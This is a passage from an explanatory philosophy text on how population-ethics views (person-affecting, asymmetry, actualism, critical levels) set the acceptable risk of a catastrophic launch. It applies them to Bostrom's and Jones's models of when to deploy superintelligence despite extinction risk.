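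This differs slightly from setting the possible-person weight, w, to 0, because contractualists compare individual complaints rather than adding them up. In the running example everyone has 40 years left, so each person, considering only their own prospects, would accept a risk of up to 20%. Real people differ in age. Someone with ten years left breaks even at 50%, while a newborn with 80 years left breaks even at 10 / (10 + 80), or about 11%. If the person with the most to lose can reject the launch, the limit is close to 11% even if the unborn are not counted.

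Beard and Kaczmarek think that contractualism can take more account of merely possible people than Finneron-Burns allows. They use Parfit's distinction to argue that if existing can be good for a person, that person could have a claim to exist, though perhaps a weaker one than a living person's claim to be helped. A contractualist can reply that a claim needs someone to hold it. The people who would complain about extinction come into existence if we refuse to launch, but they never do if we launch and everyone dies. The views below also disagree about whether to consider complaints from people whose existence depends on our choice.

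### Presentism and necessitarianism

Presentism counts only people alive at the time of the decision. In the running example, it gives the familiar break-even risk of 20%.

Presentism excludes too many people. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* describes someone who leaves broken glass lying around for ten years, until it injures an eight-year-old. The child did not exist when the glass fell, so presentism implies that the decision to leave it there had no moral significance. On the same grounds, a government could ignore most of the harm from leaking nuclear waste.

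Necessitarianism counts all necessary people, including those not yet born. If the child would have been born whether or not the glass was cleared up, her injury counts. In an extinction decision, the only unborn people it counts are babies already on the way, so including them changes little. Suppose there are about 100 million of them, and each would live 80 years without the launch or 90 if it succeeds. The gain rises from 80 to 81 billion years and the loss from 320 to 328 billion, so the break-even risk falls from 20% to 19.8%.

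### When different people survive

Necessitarianism has more trouble with disasters that humanity survives. Suppose a launch could not kill anyone and would give each present person ten more years of life, but would damage the planet so badly that each of the trillion later people lived 40 years instead of 80. The launch would also change who was born, so eventually everyone on the damaged planet would be a different person from those who would otherwise have lived.

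A necessitarian would count a gain of 80 billion years and almost no loss, although later generations would live 40,000 billion fewer years in total. If the same trillion people would exist either way, they would be necessary people, and the view would firmly forbid the launch. The non-identity problem thus arises for a go or no-go rule, because the verdict would depend on whether the launch altered the timing of conceptions, which seems strange.

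Thomas calls a view "narrow" if it allows us to create a worse-off person instead of a different, better-off one, and "wide" if it requires us to prefer the better-off person, as though the two were the same person. He is unsure which is right. One argument for the narrow view, from the philosopher David Boonin, is that it does not seem wrong to create a horse with a modest but good life instead of a human being with a much better one. But that may be because they belong to different species. When both possible groups are human, it is much harder to believe that a damaged planet is acceptable because its inhabitants would not have existed if the planet were healthy.

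A necessitarian could accept this result. Someone designing a rule for dangerous technologies would find that difficult, because a failed launch might leave survivors with poor lives instead of killing everyone, and the view would then leave out nearly all the harm.

### Actualism at a 5% risk

Actualists count everyone who ever exists and nobody else. They can protect the child who steps on the glass, whatever determined her identity, and still leave out people who never live. In *What is Moral Actualism*, Bax gives the example of Kalani, who moves to New York and so never has the baby she could have had. Kalani's choice cannot violate that baby's interests, so she need not consider them.

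For present people, a launch with a 5% risk of extinction offers an expected gain of 0.95 × 80 = 76 billion years and an expected loss of 0.05 × 320 = 16 billion, for a net gain of 60 billion. But if the trillion later people count, the launch also exposes 80,000 billion years of their lives to a 5% risk, and this expected loss of 4,000 billion outweighs the gain. This assumes for simplicity that a successful launch doesn't change who the later people are.

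| What happens | Later people exist? | Expected value of launching (billion years) | Verdict on launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | Yes | −3,940 | Would have been wrong |
| Launch succeeds | Yes | −3,940 | Was wrong |
| Launch kills everyone | No | +60 | Was right |

On this accounting, launching is right only if it kills everyone. The risk and the available evidence are the same in all three rows, but the catastrophe removes from the count the people whose interests would have made launching wrong.

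If the launch does change who is born, the result is just as odd. Suppose existing counts as a benefit for those who actually exist. After a successful launch, the later people would owe their lives to it, so launching would have been right. Without a launch, a different trillion people would exist, and launching would have been wrong because it would have prevented their existence. Either choice would therefore be right for the people who exist because of it.

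Hare (2007) raises this kind of objection in *Voices from another world*, arguing that under actualism an action's moral status can depend on whether someone performs it. That makes actualism almost useless as a rule for deciding whether to go ahead, because decision-makers need a verdict before they act and can't find out who counts until afterwards.

Bax defends actualism against Hare with a version that judges each action by its effects on the people who would exist if someone performed it. The status of each of Kalani's options, moving and staying, then doesn't depend on which she chooses. A launch is harder to assess this way because it could lead to either of two populations, one with a trillion later people and one without them. If we wait to see which population exists, we get the results in the table above again. If we count everyone who might exist after a launch, we include the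 later people, and the break-even risk is 0.1% instead of 20%.

Gustafsson (2024) objects to actualism on different grounds. He constructs a case in which utilitarianism restricted to the actual population prescribes choices that are worse for everyone whose interests matter. In another case, its total and average versions prescribe choices that are worse for everyone, without exception. These results are especially awkward for actualists, who usually hold their view because they think morality should be about what is good or bad for real people.

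### Neutrality and what it cancels

Jan Narveson thought morality should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. On this view, the trillion later lives in the running example seem to add nothing to either side, so the break-even risk stays at 20%.

John Broome showed that it is hard to say what "neutral" means here. Suppose it means that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without her. Then a world where Linda lives for 50 years is as good as one where she never exists, and so is a world where she lives for 80. Those two worlds would then be equally good. But Linda is better off with 80 years, and nobody else is affected, so the world where she lives longer is better.

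The usual solution is to hold that the world with Linda is neither better than, worse than, nor as good as the world without her. The critical-range views in the previous section work this way. For example, a range from 0 to 100 years makes an 80-year life neutral.

Broome's further objection, that supposedly neutral lives can cancel real harms, applies to benefits as well. Suppose a safe launch gives eight billion people ten more years each, or 80 billion years in total, and also leads to ten billion extra people who live happily for 80 years. At a critical level of 100, each extra life counts as −20 years. Together they count as −200 billion years, so at that level the launch has less value than no launch. It is therefore not better overall, although it benefits everyone alive and harms nobody. A neutral addition ought to leave other gains and losses as they were, but here it can prevent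 us from concluding anything about them.

With this range, neutrality no longer supports the 20% figure. At a critical level of 0, the break-even risk in the running example is 0.1%. At a critical level of 100, preventing a trillion lives counts as such a large gain that launching is better even if it is certain to kill everyone. So launching is better at risks below 0.1% and not worse at any higher risk. Someone who chose neutrality to focus on people already alive could not conclude that killing them all was a bad outcome.

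### The asymmetry and the miserable minority

The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have no moral reason to create people because their lives would be happy, but we do have a reason not to create people whose lives would be miserable, meaning not worth living. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* traces the combination of these two claims to a 1967 article by Narveson.

A natural explanation appeals to the idea of a victim. If we create someone with a miserable life, she exists and can complain, but if we don't create someone who would have been happy, nobody exists to complain. *Actualism, asymmetry and extinction* makes a similar argument about preferences. A person in pain prefers not to be in pain, which counts against creating her. A person who is never created has no unsatisfied preference that would count in favour of creating her.

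This explanation fits many people's judgements about having children, but a large enough future will contain some miserable lives. Suppose that ten billion of the trillion later people in the running example, or 1%, have wretched lives, and that each year of those lives is as bad as a good year is good. Not launching then leads to 800 billion bad years. If later people's good years count for nothing, extinction prevents those bad years and takes 320 billion good years from present people, so it counts as a net gain of 480 billion years. A successful launch gains only 80 billion, so on this accounting a failed launch would be better than a successful one.

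For smaller shares, the break-even risk is 80 / (400 − b), where b is the number of bad life-years in billions.

| Share of later life-years that are bad | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.2% | 33% |
| 0.3% | 50% |
| 0.4% | 100% |
| 1% | None: extinction is better than not launching |

This version of the asymmetry makes the launch decision depend on the share of miserable lives over thousands of years, which nobody can predict to within a fraction of a percentage point. The larger the future population, the smaller the share needed to make extinction no worse than not launching. With 10¹⁷ later people instead of a trillion, one miserable life in 25 million would be enough.

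One reply is that examples about extinction mislead us because they bring in irrelevant intuitions about the value of preserving species, cultures, traditions and knowledge, a point Knutsson credits to the philosopher Christopher Meacham. These intuitions may explain why people dislike that the asymmetry permits humanity to die out peacefully, but they do not explain away the calculation above, which includes none of these values and still counts killing eight billion people as an improvement.

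Another reply is to forbid killing regardless of the total. Torres observes that many pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, forbid any way of causing extinction that involves suffering or cuts lives short. A ban on killing would block the conclusion that we should deliberately destroy humanity. But a launch decision involves a risk of killing, and a ban on every such risk would also forbid driving. The ban would therefore need a limit on acceptable risk, and the asymmetry's own accounting would not help set it.

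### Conditional reasons

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to promote, as if more of it were always better. On his account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares them to our reasons to keep promises. We have a reason to keep a promise we've made, but no reason to make extra promises just so we can keep them.

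Both halves of the asymmetry seem to follow. We can satisfy the condition "if a person exists, she has a good life" by creating someone happy or by creating nobody, so it gives us no reason to prefer creating the happy person. Creating someone miserable violates it, much like making a promise we are bound to break. The comparison with promises also suggests an answer to the non-identity problem. If we are going to make one of two promises, it makes sense to choose the one we can keep better. Likewise, we can have a reason to create the person who would live better if we are going to create one of two people.

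If we apply conditional reasons to a launch, the deaths of present people count against it, but the loss of happy later lives does not. The break-even risk stays at 20% if all later lives would be good. But conditional reasons alone do not solve the problem of the miserable minority. Ten billion people will have lives that violate the condition if humanity survives, and nobody will if everyone dies, just as someone who makes no promises never breaks one. Frick could appeal to his separate view that humanity is valuable in itself, but that adds a further loss of unspecified size.

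Critics have also questioned Frick's account of the reasons themselves. *Against Conditional Beneficence* says his paper is widely regarded as the best existing defence of the asymmetry, but argues that he blurs two distinctions when he contrasts "state-regarding" reasons with reasons that concern particular people. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than earlier ones but have reservations about how much it explains. The comparison with promises is also open to a simple objection. Keeping a promise discharges a debt, so a world with more promises kept is not obviously better than one with fewer promises made. But a good life contains friendship, discovery and pleasure, which are more than the absence of a broken obligation.

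### Good lives that justify but do not require

Thomas begins with the miserable minority and offers a different solution. In a talk on his paper, he uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that only justify doing it. The prospect of happy lives may not require us to continue the human race, but it can justify doing so even though some people will be miserable. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends the related view that suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while happiness gives us a permitting reason to create it.

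Thomas supports this solution with an argument about risk. Suppose a couple could have a child who would almost certainly have an excellent life, but would have a slightly bad one if a tossed coin landed on its edge. If they had to minimize expected harm and gave no weight to happiness, they would have to not have the child. Every child faces some risk of a bad life, so the same reasoning would forbid everyone to have children, which most supporters of the asymmetry would reject.

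Three people, Ann, Bea and Cat, might be created, with three equally likely results. In each result, two have good lives at welfare level 10 and the third has a slightly bad life at −1. The person with the bad life is different in each result, so each person has good prospects. If good prospects make it permissible to create a person, it should be permissible to create all three, even though one of them is certain to have a bad life. Anyone who accepts ordinary parenthood on these grounds therefore has some reason to accept a future in which a minority have bad lives.

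This step relies on two of Thomas's general principles. The first treats two choices alike if every individual faces the same prospects in both. The second treats them alike if, in each possible state of the world, the same numbers of people face the same pairs of results. He proves that, given these principles and a third about scaling up the population, a theory's implications for choices without risk determine its implications for risky ones. Every go or no-go rule needs a way to extend a theory to risky choices, and most person-affecting views lack one.

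Thomas also asks which of two options we ought to choose, instead of ranking outcomes from best to worst. This lets him avoid Broome's argument about Linda. We may choose a world without her over one where she lives for 50 years or one where she lives for 80, but we ought to choose 80 over 50. However, these pairwise verdicts can run in a circle. Suppose Adam can live alone at welfare level 100, live with two other people with all three at 105, or live at 95 with the other two at 125 each. On some versions of the asymmetry, we ought to choose the second option over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third. To choose among more than two options, Thomas borrows a method from voting theory, where majorities can form similar circles. The problem does not arise in a decision between launching and never launching, because there are only two options.

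### Thomas's rules applied to the launch

In billions of years of life, a launch with risk p changes the expected welfare of present people by

(1 − p) × 80 − p × 320 = 80 − 400p

and the expected welfare of later people by −80,000p. On the version Thomas finds most natural, which is narrow and "soft", the second amount can cancel the first but cannot reverse it. If p is 5%, present people gain 60 and later people lose 4,000. The loss cancels the gain, so both launching and not launching are permissible. Below about 0.1%, the gain to present people is larger than the loss to later people, and we ought to launch. Above 20%, present people lose as well, and we ought not to.

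On "hard" versions, good later lives can make up for bad later lives, but never for costs to people who exist anyway. The later people in the running example then make no difference, and the limit is 20%. Thomas finds it puzzling that happy lives could justify creating miserable ones but not even a small cost to the living. Many philosophers still prefer the hard version, partly because they think we should feed a starving child before creating a new, happy one.

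The table applies three of his views to the running example and to two variations. In one variation, 1% of later people have miserable lives. In the other, all later lives are good, and a successful launch gives each later person ten extra years of life but changes who those people are.

| View | Running example | 1% of later lives miserable | Success improves later lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Required below 0.1%, optional up to 20%, forbidden above | Required below 0.1%, optional at any higher risk | Required below 11%, optional up to 20%, forbidden above |
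| Narrow, hard | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wide, hard | 20% | 20% | 97% |

The miserable minority is a problem for the soft view. Extinction would take 320 billion years of life from present people and prevent 800 billion bad years, leaving a net reason for extinction of 480 billion years. The 79,200 billion good years that extinction would also prevent can cancel this reason but cannot turn it into a reason for survival. A launch that was certain to kill everyone would therefore be optional. On the hard views, the good years cancel the bad ones before we consider present people, so their deaths count in full against the launch.

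The wide view gives the most surprising figure. It treats improvements to later lives as benefits even if they go to different people, so it can condemn the launch that damages the planet. But it still gives no weight to good lives that never begin. If the launch succeeds, later people gain 10,000 billion years, and if it kills everyone, their absence counts for nothing. Launching is then better as long as

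80 − 400p + 10,000 × (1 − p) > 0

which holds for any risk below about 97%. When later people's possible losses count too, as on the total view, the limit is about 11%. A developer who cites benefits to future generations but leaves their possible absence out of the loss is using something close to this wide, hard view.

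## How does the choice change when an AI system would be launched?

In the running example, a successful launch gives each living person ten extra years. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom supposes a far larger benefit, in which superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses human abilities, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only people who already exist. Under these assumptions, a launch would lengthen their lives on average even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone.

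Bostrom's argument starts from the dangers of not launching. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people alive today will be dead within a few decades. He compares building superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some writers use.

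### Launching now or never

In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have a chance of between 0.05% and 0.08% of dying in any given year. If that chance stayed at about 0.07% for life, people would live another 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching gives them more expected years than never launching when

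(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

p < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97.1%

The break-even formula gives the same answer, about 97%, because each person could gain 1,360 years or lose 40. The limit for the wide view in the previous section was also about 97%, by coincidence. At a risk of exactly 97%, the average person would gain two years.

How much people would gain from a successful launch matters as much as the decision to count only the living. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6% for the long life and 66.7% for the short one.

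Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative because he leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers. Someone might doubt that AI could reverse ageing, but the doubt would have to be very strong to change the overall result. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise gave them 60, the average would be 194 years and the limit would still be 79%.

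### Choosing a date

People may also be able to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ the yearly rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%. Let r be the continuous rate at which safety research reduces p, the risk of launching. If p falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Waiting has two benefits for each living person. The chance of dying in the launch falls by r × p a year, and avoiding that death is worth 1/m₁ years. The person also lives through the waiting time itself, which adds one year of life per year. The cost is that people may die before the launch. This happens at the rate m₀, and each person who dies early misses a launch that would have given them (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. The best moment to launch is when the benefits and the cost are equal:

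r × p / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁

Multiplying by m₁ gives

r × p + m₁ = m₀ − m₀ × p

and collecting the terms with p gives

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

People should launch at once if the risk is already at or below this level, and otherwise wait until it falls that far. The accepted risk does not depend on the date, so people who repeat the calculation later with the same rates will not keep postponing the launch.

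With safety improving by 10% a year, the accepted risk is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6%. Reaching that level takes about eight months from a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years from 50%.

Both very slow and very fast progress favour short waits. If safety improves by only 1% a year, the accepted risk is 69%, so people should launch immediately at a starting risk of 50%, because waiting would achieve too little before many of them died. If it improves by 90% a year, they should accept only about a 1% risk, but the wait from 20% is just 1.3 years. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives about 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, apparently a misprint.)

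### Discounting, risk aversion and safety tests

A discount rate makes centuries of extra life much less valuable. A rate of 3% a year lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to 44%. The timing formula changes less, because the discount rate is added to m₀ and r in the denominator. The table shows how long people should wait in several of Bostrom's models when safety improves by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
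|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after launch twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A better life after the launch justifies a shorter wait, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress in reducing risk, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately if the risk is above 34%. When the benefit is that large, people mainly want to be sure of reaching it, so they have reason to wait while the risk is falling quickly.

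To represent risk aversion, Bostrom mainly uses a curve based on health-economics research, which makes a 1,400-year life about 14 times as valuable as a 40-year one, rather than 35 times. Without discounting, this lowers the now-or-never limit only to 93%. A person who thought the long life was only twice as valuable would have a limit of 50%. Bostrom considers a similar view, that life beyond about 70 adds little, and agrees that it would make the best launch date much later. He rejects it because people today may find extra years unattractive mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

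Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest soon after a superintelligent system exists, when they can study it directly before releasing it. In one scenario, the system is available now, and risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for another five years, and 2% a year after that. If the starting risk is 20%, people should wait 1.3 years, until the end of the second stage. If the system is still ten years away and they can speed up its development, they should launch 8.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means developing the system quickly, then pausing before launch.

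In his last model, nobody knows how risky the system is. The starting risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a test each time their work has reduced it by another fifth. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by 14 months and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people can launch sooner when the results are good. With testing, people therefore need a policy for responding to evidence rather than a launch date fixed in advance.

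All these results depend on how soon people expect to die. Under the basic formula, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of 48%, and a newborn with 80 years left should accept 10%. From a starting risk of 20%, the older person would launch immediately, while the newborn's parents would want to wait more than six years. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. A cure for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would favour a later one. If people already lived 1,400 years on average, m₀ would equal m₁ and the accepted risk would be zero. With discounting and a better life after the launch, people would still launch eventually, but they could wait much longer.

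### When possible people dominate

Bostrom planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too, but left it for future work, which he says "might never get done." The calculations in this part are original to this reference and use his assumptions about safety progress.

Suppose that so many people could live later that their existence outweighs everything else. A failed launch ends humanity, and a successful one removes the background extinction risk, b. The best date is then the one that gives humanity the greatest chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of a failed launch by r × p. It also carries a risk b that humanity ends before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. These balance when

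r × p = b × (1 − p)

p = b / (b + r)

This is Bostrom's formula with the death rate of individuals replaced by the death rate of humanity, which a successful launch reduces to zero. If b is 0.1% a year and safety improves by 10% a year, the accepted risk is 0.001 / 0.1064, or 0.9%. Reaching that level from a starting risk of 20% takes 29 years.

| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 29 years |
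|---|---|---|
| Risk accepted | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Expected remaining life of someone alive now | 1,121 years | 692 years |
| Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | 81% | 96% |

Waiting 29 years to launch is better for possible future people because it raises humanity's chance of a long future by 15 percentage points, but it is worse for people now alive, about half of whom would die of ordinary causes before the launch.

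Binder published a similar timing model in 2021. As Bostrom summarizes it, people weigh the background risk that builds up while they wait against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If safety improves at a constant rate, the model gives the same formula, b / (b + r). The two models give different dates mainly because Binder's concerns the survival of humanity, while Bostrom's concerns the survival of individuals. At the safety rate used here, they would give the same date if the background extinction risk were about 2.4% a year, nearly as high as an average person's yearly risk of dying.

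We can also count both groups. Suppose a successful launch secures a trillion later lives of 80 years, as in the running example, and each of them has weight w. The value of launching on a given date is then the expected life-years of present people plus w times 80,000 billion years, multiplied by humanity's chance of surviving to enjoy them. (This leaves out people born during the wait.)

| Weight of later people | Wait | Risk accepted |
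|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 0.01 | 1.2 years | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.2 years | 11.6% |
| 1 | 19 years | 2.7% |
| Later people outweigh everything else | 29 years | 0.9% |

A small weight has less effect here than in the first section. A weight of 0.01 delays the launch by only about six months, whereas it cut the tolerable risk by two-thirds there. Living people could each gain 1,360 years here instead of ten, so a trillion later lives don't outweigh their interests as easily. But with 10¹⁷ later lives, even a weight of one in ten thousand would delay the launch by more than 27 years.

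The 29-year figure also depends on the background extinction risk and the rate of safety progress, and nobody knows either well. If background extinction risk is 1% a year, the accepted risk is 8.7% and the wait is about eight years. If it is 0.01% a year, the wait is 51 years. The rate of safety progress has a different effect. The table compares the two rules for a starting risk of 20%, with b at 0.1% a year.

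| Yearly safety progress | Only existing people count | Possible people dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Wait 79 years, accept 9.1% |
| 10% | Wait 8 months, accept 18.6% | Wait 29 years, accept 0.9% |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years, accept 3.4% | Wait 7.1 years, accept 0.14% |
| 90% | Wait 1.3 years, accept 1.0% | Wait 2.7 years, accept 0.04% |

When safety improves quickly, people who disagree about whether merely possible people count disagree much less about when to launch. The risks they would accept still differ by a factor of more than 20, but if risk falls by 90% a year, it drops from the higher level to the lower in only 16 months. Research that speeds up safety work therefore makes the launch safer and also brings the two sides' preferred dates closer together, which both should welcome.

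Progress could also slow down. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is available now, and risk falls quickly for 1.3 years, then by 10% a year for five years, then by only 2% a year after that. From a starting risk of 20%, he finds that the best choice is to wait 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%. If possible people dominate the calculation, the best wait is about 20 years and the accepted risk is 4.7%. That risk is five times the one accepted under steady progress, because the later years of waiting reduce risk so little.

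The disagreement extends to the first half of Bostrom's slogan. If the system is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, he would give up most of those years to launch sooner. But if possible people dominate and the starting risk is 20%, all ten years are worth keeping, because each reduces the risk of a failed launch by more than the 0.1% background risk it adds.

A wait of decades would be much harder to organize than one of months. Bostrom thinks a pause would do the least harm if the leading developer used up its lead over competitors, but he puts current leads at a few months. A longer pause would require governments to act, probably together. He warns that it might drive development into secret or military programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or turn into a permanent ban. If these dangers added 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing humanity's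 future, b would rise to 0.6% and the accepted risk would rise to 5.4%. The best wait would then fall from 29 years to about 12. Someone who counts possible people therefore has reason to care about how a pause would work as well as how long it would last.

### Counting possible people can favour a launch

If people must launch now or never, the rate of safety progress is irrelevant. Let s₀ be humanity's chance of surviving in the long run without the launch, and s₁ its chance after a successful one. If the future is equally valuable either way and possible people dominate, launching is better when

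(1 − p) × s₁ > s₀

p < 1 − s₀ / s₁

If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving without the launch and a 90% chance after a successful one, the limit on acceptable risk is 1 − 50/90, or about 44%. Someone who counts a trillion unborn people could therefore accept a risk hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% limit in the running example, because here a successful launch nearly doubles the chance that those people will exist.

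The limit depends heavily on how safe humanity already is. If its chances are 90% without the launch and 95% after a successful one, the limit is about 5%. If they are 1% and 90%, the limit is about 99%, which is higher than Bostrom's limit for existing people. If AI made the long-run future less secure even after a successful launch, s₁ would be lower than s₀, and launching would be worse at any level of risk. Anyone who uses this argument for launching must therefore defend a pessimistic estimate of humanity's prospects without AI and an optimistic estimate with it.

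The earlier paper *Differential technological development* tried to compare these dangers using a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. On a simple interpretation, faster progress towards advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because the world would spend less time facing the other risks without AI's help. Such a survey is weak evidence about these probabilities, but the result shows that concern for future generations does not automatically favour delay.

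The same point holds in an extreme case where a launch has a 99% chance of killing everyone and no research can make it safer. Someone who counts only existing people should never launch, since 1% of 1,400 years is less than 40. But if background extinction risk stays at 0.1% a year forever, humanity is certain to die out eventually without the launch. When possible people dominate, the launch is then worth making, because a 1% chance of permanent safety is better than none. This is another example of the fanaticism that is a problem for the total view. The conclusion also depends on the background risk never falling. If humanity could become safe in some other way, s₀ would be above zero, and even a small s₀ would rule out the launch.

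The 44% limit is misleading if waiting is possible, because showing that a launch is better than no launch does not show that it is better than a later launch. If a launch has a 30% risk, and humanity's chance of survival is 50% without a launch and 90% after a successful one, launching now gives humanity a 63% chance, which is better than never launching. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting ten years lowers it to about 10% and raises humanity's chance to about 80%, even after subtracting a 1% chance of extinction during the wait.

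### What economists assume about later generations

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, studies a related choice, in which AI makes people richer instead of making them live longer. The AI speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction in any year that it runs. Jones finds that whether to run it depends above all on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction can be worthwhile. With stronger risk aversion (a coefficient of 2 or more, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), people should be much more cautious.

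A simplified calculation with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, each year of running it carries a 1% risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running AI for another year is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that year is then as bad as a 10% rise in consumption is good. With logarithmic utility, people reach that point only when they are 55 times as rich, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of 33%. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, they reach it when they are 57% richer, after about four and a half years and a total risk of 4.4%. With this higher coefficient, their well-being could never rise by more than a sixth, however rich they became, so further growth would soon add too little to justify the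 risk.

In *The AI Dilemma*, a summary and extension of Jones's work, Houlden (2024) points out that Jones's simplest model has no population growth. The model also has a constant discount rate, and consumption stays higher after people switch the AI off. If each later generation is as large as the present one and as rich as AI has made it, later people have the same ratio of possible loss to possible gain as living people, so counting them doesn't change the result. Jones's 1-in-3 result therefore comes from assuming that a successful gamble would benefit future generations as much as us, not from ignoring them.

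This assumption is weaker if the economy would grow without AI, and Houlden extends the model to allow for this. Later generations would then become rich even if nobody ran the AI, so they would gain less from it, but they would still lose everything if humanity went extinct. In that case, counting them is a reason to run the AI for a shorter time.

Jones also considers AI that reduces death rates. According to Bostrom, this greatly increases the total risk that people should tolerate in Jones's model. Longer lives differ from higher consumption because a person who already has enough money may still have good use for another century of life. Jones's and Bostrom's results are therefore more similar than they seem. In both, the acceptable risk is high when the benefit remains valuable in large quantities, and much lower when it doesn't.

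In a later paper, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones asks how much society should spend on making AI safer. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged more than 8% of GDP, compared with the roughly 4% the United States gave up to limit deaths from Covid-19. Even modest altruism towards future generations raised the figure substantially. Spending nothing was best mainly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. So people who care only about the living already have reason to spend heavily on safety, although they would accept a much higher remaining risk than people who count future generations.

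### Do existing people care only about their own years?

The most direct criticism of Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out much of what existing people want. Many want humanity to continue after they die, and a person-affecting view can count both that wish and the loss Scheffler describes.

When Bostrom discusses concern for others, he mainly considers concern for other living people. Grandparents might prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and younger people an earlier one for the sake of their parents, so he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. He mentions preferences about possible future generations only in a footnote. When critics raised this online, he agreed that people have such preferences, but said they belonged in the analysis of extinction risk that he had set aside. That division is reasonable, but it means his results leave out some of what matters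 to existing people.

How much difference would these wishes make? Suppose each living person considers the end of humanity as bad as losing k years of their own life, in addition to the 40 they would actually lose. The now-or-never limit becomes

1,360 / (1,400 + k)

If k is 100 years, the limit falls only from 97% to 91%. To lower it to 10%, people would have to care about humanity's survival as much as about 12,200 years of their own lives. Concern for posterity that seems strong by ordinary standards therefore has little effect when the alternative is a 1,400-year life and every year counts equally. It has more effect if people value such long lives less. If someone thinks a 1,400-year life is only twice as good as a 40-year one, the limit is 50%, and caring about humanity's survival as much as about 40 years of their own life would lower it to 33%.

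Critics have also applied the rule to the past. If people in the fourteenth century could have chosen between ordinary lives and a gamble with a 4% chance of living 1,400 years, the rule would have favoured the gamble, and we would probably never have been born. A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that this would have made nobody worse off. But the example makes the view's drawback easier to see, because we are the merely possible people in it.

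### A 97% chance that everyone dies, or certain death for 97%?

Bostrom notes that p can be either the probability that everyone dies or the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. This led a critic to compare two launches. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The average person can expect 42 years either way, so the two launches score equally in the now-or-never model, just ahead of never launching.

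Most people would find the second launch monstrous. But it leaves 240 million survivors, who could have children and continue human history, while the first launch will almost certainly leave nobody. Anyone who gives merely possible people even a little weight has a reason to think the first is worse. So if we refuse to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest, it is hard to see why we should accept a 97% risk of extinction.

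Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The first reply is fair, since his later models include other considerations. But those models also allow high risks, where the same comparison applies. In the basic timing model, a launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone scores the same as one certain to kill 18.6% of people, or about 1.5 billion.

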